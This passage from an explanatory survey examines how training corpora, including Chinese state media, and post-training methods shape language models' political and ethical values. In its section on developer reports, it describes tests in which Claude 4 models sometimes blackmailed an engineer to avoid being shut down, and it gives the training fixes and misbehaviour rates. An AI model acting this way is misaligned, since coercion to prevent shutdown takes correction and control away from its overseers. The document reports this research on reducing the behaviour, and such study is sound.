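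The team put about 134 questions per country to four models, once in English and once in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom scores. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in the national language tended to favour that country compared with their answers in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly less so. The project's *Cross-National Audit* page reports the same relationship for newer models.

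The pattern was weaker for questions about leaders, particularly with the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency to avoid judging politicians. It may also be because the questions covered opposition figures as well as incumbents, and praise for an opposition leader is not support for the regime.

### Other explanations

Chinese people may simply think better of their government than foreigners do, and write accordingly. The team responds that scripted news moved Llama further than other Chinese text did. This shows that the scripts have their own effect, but not that they explain most of the gap in commercial models. For every Chinese document with a match, CulturaX has about 60 without one, so general text could have a larger total effect even if each document had a much smaller one.

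The general web text is also an imperfect control, because the team matched it to the scripted articles by length, not subject. Much of it presumably isn't about politics. A fairer comparison would use political writing by Chinese speakers whom the state doesn't censor, such as those living abroad.

The gap between languages could also arise if English-language text is unusually critical of China. In the 37-country study, the researchers replaced English with Spanish and with Chinese as the comparison language. The results were mostly the same, except for Claude Sonnet in the comparison with Chinese. But China isn't one of the 37 countries, so these results don't show whether this explanation holds for China.

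Developers may also tune their models differently in different languages. If they do most of their tuning in English, more of the corpus's influence would remain in other languages. This is more plausible than several competing American companies all choosing to make their models more favorable to Beijing in Chinese. The Llama experiment gives this explanation some support. The gap appeared when every copy received the same mostly English instructions, and the effect of the state text shrank when the team translated those instructions into Chinese. If this explanation is right, training text and tuning both contribute to the gap, though nobody outside the companies can say how much each does.

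*Model Audit*, also on the project's website, repeats the comparison with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Six language models served as judges. All nine were more favourable to China in Chinese. Unlike the original study, *Model Audit* excludes questions that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

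DeepSeek V4 Pro, from China, had a small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models with one another in the same language, found it the most favourable to China in both languages. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model is nearly free of state influence, because that influence may affect all of its answers.

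In the 37-country study, countries with a free press also tend to be richer, and their languages may have more text online. The team checked whether models were more positive about everything in the languages of less free countries. For questions about the United States and China, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared, although the languages of less free countries favoured China somewhat. Five other measures of censorship and media freedom gave similar results. None of these checks controls for national wealth or the amount of text in a language, so the cross-national result is best read as support for the Chinese case, not as separate proof.

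The referee who objected to the Llama experiment also called the findings unsurprising, because earlier studies had already shown that models' political answers depend on the language of the question. Waight and colleagues replied that their contribution was to connect those answers to state media and measure the influence. Their reply is fair, since the earlier studies the referee cited tested finished models. They concede that each of their six results has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence best explains them all. The evidence is strong that official text is in the corpora and can shift a model's answers, but it is still unknown how much of the gap in any commercial model that text causes.

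### How an institution can outweigh a population

Chinese speakers are underrepresented in Common Crawl, where Chinese has a representation ratio of about 0.4. Yet the Chinese state's wording appears on up to a quarter of the Chinese-language pages about some political subjects. A corpus can therefore underrepresent a population and still give a lot of weight to the institution that governs it.

Censorship adds to this in a way that searching a corpus can't measure. Suppose a country is evenly split on a policy, and people write 500 web pages for it and 500 against. The government gets its own script onto another 300 pages, and its censors remove 400 of the pages against the policy.

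| What the government does | Pages for | Pages against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Spreads its script | 800 | 500 | 62% |
| Censors critics | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Both | 800 | 100 | 89% |

The country ends up with 900 pages instead of 1,000, so its representation ratio hardly changes. An auditor who searched for the script would find it on a third of the pages, but would find no trace of the 400 pages that the censors removed. In this example, those removals change the balance more than the script does.

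Models are also more likely to memorise phrases that appear often in their training data. Deduplication removes only some of this repetition. CulturaX had already been deduplicated, but 3.1 million matching documents remained, probably because most of them share only some passages with the official articles. A pipeline like Olmo 3's, which also removes long passages that recur across pages, might filter out more of this text.

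State media are also easy to collect. Their outlets are often free to read because they don't depend on subscriptions, while newspapers such as the New York Times block crawlers or sue AI companies. As independent publishers withdraw, official text makes up a larger share of what is still available. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on models has so far been unintended, but warn that governments now have a reason to publish text in order to influence them.

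Institutions with no interest in propaganda can have the same kind of influence. In a smaller test, the team asked three models at what age a child should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main languages of 59 countries. When a country's official advice differed from American advice, the models still gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. They were more likely to give the country's own advice when a larger share of its language's speakers lived there. For GPT-4o, the estimated chance rose from 8% for a country with 60% of its language's speakers to about 17% for one with 98%. A parent who asks in the national language may therefore get a foreign health agency's schedule.

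## How post-training changes the values learned from the corpus

After pretraining, a company tunes its model on sample answers, raters' judgements and written principles that it chooses. This tuning, rather than the corpus, may explain part of the gap between chatbots' answers in Chinese and English, and it is a possible explanation for nearly every other finding about a finished model. If tuning replaces whatever values the model picked up from the web, who wrote the corpus matters much less.

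### Sample answers and preferences

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict each token of the answer, much as it did in pretraining. People working for the developer may write the answers, but often another language model does. Alpaca, a popular dataset from Stanford, started with 175 examples written by people, and an OpenAI model wrote nearly all of the final set of about 52,000. In WildChat, users wrote the prompts and ChatGPT wrote the answers.

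Preference optimisation usually comes next. A person or a language model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the classic method, the developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores 1.1 higher than another should therefore win about 75% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model that this process approximates:

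new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a model's answers either support or oppose rent control, and the ratings multiply the odds of an opposing answer by four.

| Opposing answers before | Opposing answers after |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

Models that start with different leanings express different opinions even after training on the same ratings. So in theory, preference optimisation adjusts a model's earlier leanings rather than replacing them.

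Two newer methods don't use a separate reward model. DPO (direct preference optimisation) makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops this comparison and trains the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one by a set margin.

### Tracking opinions during post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) measured how models' opinions changed during both stages. They used four base models: the 3 and 8 billion parameter models from Meta's Llama 3 family, and the 4 and 8 billion parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They fine-tuned copies of each on Alpaca or on the English part of WildChat and saved them at regular intervals.

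The test questions came from PRISM, a 2024 dataset with 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. The team turned the prompts into questions and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each saved model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the team averaged the probabilities by topic. Two researchers checked 100 classifications and reported 92% agreement.

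Fine-tuning changed the models' stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15.

The datasets tend toward the same stances as the models trained on them. When the team classified the examples most similar to its questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals of some kind and 38% gave a balanced account, so models trained on WildChat seem to learn ChatGPT's tendency to avoid taking sides. Alpaca's 67% may mostly reflect a tendency to agree. It includes support for both the death penalty and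 gay rights, so it doesn't indicate a political leaning.

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets. A language model rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and people rated those in HH-RLHF. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift", but some of their own results show more drift than that. The table shows how many percentage points UltraFeedback added to the probability of a supportive answer.

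| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Immigration | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Climate change action | 20 | 1 | 27 |

On immigration, SimPO increased support slightly more than fine-tuning on Alpaca had in the smaller Llama model. Most of the added support replaced neutral answers. DPO also reduced neutral answers, but on immigration and climate it mainly increased opposition, by 10 points on each topic.

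To explain why preference training didn't have a larger effect, the researchers examined the pairs of answers. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style. They therefore built a dataset with a clear contrast by having a Qwen model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer was always marked as preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was.

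With this data, DPO increased the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points when support was the preferred stance. When opposition was preferred, the model moved partway toward it, but opposition didn't become its most common stance. SimPO increased support by 15 points when support was preferred. PPO changed support by at most 2 points in either case, which the team attributes to the penalty for diverging from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

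The DPO result fits the explanation that ordinary preference data contains too little contrast in values. The results for the other two methods fit it poorly, because on immigration both methods increased support more with UltraFeedback than with data designed to increase it. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments may not have started from the same fine-tuned model. But it suggests that preference training can also change a model's stance indirectly, perhaps by rewarding a more direct or helpful style.

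The finding about fine-tuning is better supported. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

### Why this doesn't settle the question about pretraining

Every run in the study started from a finished base model, and the researchers explicitly leave pretraining to later work. They measured how much fine-tuning changes a model, not how much of an existing difference between two models it removes.

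Suppose one base model supports immigration in 20% of its answers and another in 40%, because their corpora differ. Fine-tuning on the same examples might bring both to 70%, which would erase the effect of the corpora. Or it might bring them to 60% and 80%, which would preserve the 20-point difference. The average shift is 40 points in both cases, so the average shift alone does not indicate whether fine-tuning erased the effect of the corpora.

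ChatGPT learned from web text before it wrote the answers in WildChat, so a model fine-tuned on those answers may indirectly absorb some of that text's influence. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found in controlled experiments that value preferences can pass from a teacher model to a student model in this way. It also found that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion in the text a model learns from. Whether further training removed a preference depended on the training method and the mix of opinions.

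### Who the raters are

When people supply the ratings, their views could enter the model. Santurkar and colleagues suspected this had happened with OpenAI's tuned models, whose expressed views resembled those of the workers who helped tune them. But most preference datasets include little information about their raters, so outsiders can rarely check.

PRISM was an early exception. Kirk and colleagues built it by asking participants to talk to models about something related to their values, and linking each participant's ratings to their survey answers about themselves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reused PRISM's instructions for the Community Alignment dataset. Its 3,603 raters lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on their country and education.

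The raters in Community Alignment had to judge answers by their own opinions. Developers more often give raters a set of rules, and then the ratings partly reflect the values of whoever wrote the rules. A count of raters by country can also mislead, as a survey of Reddit's members can, because people who contribute more have more influence on the data. The median rater in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, but some completed many more. People who work for a data-labelling platform are also probably not typical of people in India or Brazil.

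There is less evidence on how raters' backgrounds affect what models learn. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' judgements with those of people who label offensive content. In three of its four sets of comparisons, the models were consistently furthest from annotators described as 18–30, male and from sub-Saharan Africa, and closest to those described as 30–50, female and from Oceania. In the fourth, the pattern varied from model to model. This evidence is indirect, because labelling offensive posts is a different task from choosing between a chatbot's answers, and the study compared finished models with people who hadn't necessarily helped to train them.

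Raters can influence a model's stance on an issue only if the paired answers they choose between take different stances. If both answers about immigration take the same side, even a panel that perfectly represented the world's population could not teach the model which side to take. The contents of the pairs are therefore at least as important as the raters' demographics. Bhatia and colleagues cite three earlier audits, besides their own, that found little contrast in values between preferred and rejected answers.

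*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) provides a method that could support a more detailed audit. It labels pairs of answers from six preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, against 66 values. For each value, a Qwen model estimates how likely a judge committed to that value would be to prefer one answer, the other or neither. For honesty, estimates of 80%, 5% and 15% would mean that a model could learn a lot about that value from the pair, while 5%, 5% and 90% would mean it could learn almost nothing. Applied to a whole dataset, this method would show which values the raters could have expressed and how often they chose them, provided that the Qwen model's estimates reflect what other people understand each value to mean.

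### Leanings that survive preference training

Developers build a reward model by further training an ordinary language model, and the reward model keeps some of the original model's leanings. Christian and colleagues examined ten open reward models based on either Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every token in its vocabulary. Models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those based on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". Small Llama and Gemma models without post-training showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

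The team then trained its own reward models from chat versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring them close together, and even then a gap remained between each of them and a reward model based on Qwen. In another team's pair of reward models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's training method preserves more of the original model.

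This is good evidence that the choice of base model matters, but weaker evidence that the corpus does. Llama and Gemma differ in design and size as well as in their training text, which neither Meta nor Google has released. The team also started from chat versions, so some of the initial gap may come from the companies' own post-training. Results from one-word answers about the greatest thing ever also may not carry over to opinions on subjects like welfare.

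*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used a neater design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. The researchers took two base models and the instruction dataset that went with each, then fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset. They scored the four resulting models on 32 biases to see whether sharing a base model or sharing fine-tuning data made them more alike. The biases came mainly from pretraining, though fine-tuning shifted them. Cognitive biases aren't values, but the same design would work for studying values.

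### What developers report

Written principles now guide much of post-training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants Claude models to behave, and Anthropic says the document directly shapes their behaviour. Many people inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models, contributed to it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such principles to correct a serious failure in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when a model had to act on its own using software tools, it relied on what it had learned about AI in pretraining, probably including science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI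 in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The team tried several kinds of extra fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests.

| Extra training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI behaves well and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
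| More examples with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples resembled the tests least, but they worked as well as 28 times as much text about near-copies of the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment. The results depended heavily on the last step in writing the examples, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

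Before any fine-tuning on chats, the researchers also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training with rewards. This method is continued pretraining, so one of the developer's more successful corrections worked by changing the pretraining text.

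OpenAI got a much less encouraging result from a similar idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). Its researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 models. One trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories about good AI, another on the same amount of their stories about bad AI, and the third on neither. All three then received the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

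On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the versions still differed in the expected order, though by less than in the original study. In more realistic chats, the two versions trained on stories mostly scored alike, and at least as well as the version trained without them. On one chat benchmark, the version trained on bad stories behaved better than the one trained on good stories. On tasks where the model had to act on its own, the averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the stories came too late in training.

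The text a model trains on before fine-tuning can also change what it learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One set of documents attributed the choice of cream cheese over Brie to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other to a fondness for American culture. After identical fine-tuning on conversations about cheese, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

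The researchers also used this method against misbehaviour like Claude's blackmail. Training one Qwen model on documents about a set of principles, then fine-tuning it on conversations that applied them, cut its misbehaviour rate from 68% to 5%. Neither step alone reduced the rate nearly as much. However, another Qwen model did about as well without the documents when it was fine-tuned on enough examples that included written reasoning.

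These successes may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is consistent with this, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and several failed in this way. Their best results show only that training can carry over to new situations.

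### Lasting disposition or final say

One view is that pretraining gives a model a lasting disposition, which post-training masks in some situations. This explains why reward models keep the leanings of their base models, why Claude behaved worse in situations its safety training didn't cover, and why two models learned different values from identical training about cheese. It also fits Olmo 3, whose base model leaned left before post-training on text that leaned even further left.

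The opposing view is that post-training determines the values a model expresses. This better explains why training copies of the same base model on WildChat and Alpaca gave them quite different ways of answering. It also explains why human feedback moved OpenAI's older models from moderate answers to liberal ones, and why the effects of the AI stories mostly faded in OpenAI's experiment. However, Tice and colleagues found that some of the effects in their experiment survived post-training.

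Most of the evidence fits the view that post-training largely determines how a model answers the kinds of question its examples cover, while the earlier text has more influence elsewhere, including on what the model concludes from those examples. The gap between chatbots' answers in Chinese and English may be an example. OpenAI's experiment doesn't fit this view well. Its post-training contained no lessons about good behaviour, so it should have left the effect of the stories intact. Perhaps the stories never had much effect on realistic behaviour.

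### An experiment that would separate the two

To separate the effects of the corpus and post-training, researchers would have to vary them independently. They could build two corpora that cover the same subjects in the same language and style but take opposite sides on issues such as welfare and immigration. They would pretrain a model on each corpus, then give one copy of each model one course of post-training and a second copy another. The table shows invented results for the share of answers that support a larger welfare state.

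| | Post-training A | Post-training B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus that favours welfare | 80% | 50% |
| Corpus that opposes welfare | 60% | 30% |

Here the corpus makes a difference of 20 points and the post-training a difference of 30, so both matter. If both figures under A were 70% instead and those under B stayed the same, A would have erased the influence of the corpus but B would not. An average over the whole table would hide this difference, so the researchers should report all four results and the answers of the two base models.

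They should also leave some political subjects out of the post-training. If post-training affects values only on the subjects it covers, then examples that discuss welfare but not immigration should leave a small gap between the corpora on welfare and a larger one on immigration. Repeating the test with increasing amounts of post-training would show whether the gap keeps shrinking or levels off, as it did in the reward models. The sample answers would need care, because any written by a chatbot would bring in the influence of that chatbot's own corpus.

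With three repeats, the design needs six pretraining runs and twelve rounds of post-training. At the scale Tice and colleagues used, pretraining would take about 120,000 hours on H100 chips, which a large developer could easily afford. A smaller first experiment would give Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, and its modern twin the same post-training and then ask both about married women's paid work. Any remaining gap between their answers would be hard to interpret, because their corpora differ in more than opinion. But if the gap disappeared, that would be strong evidence that post-training can override even a century's difference in attitudes.
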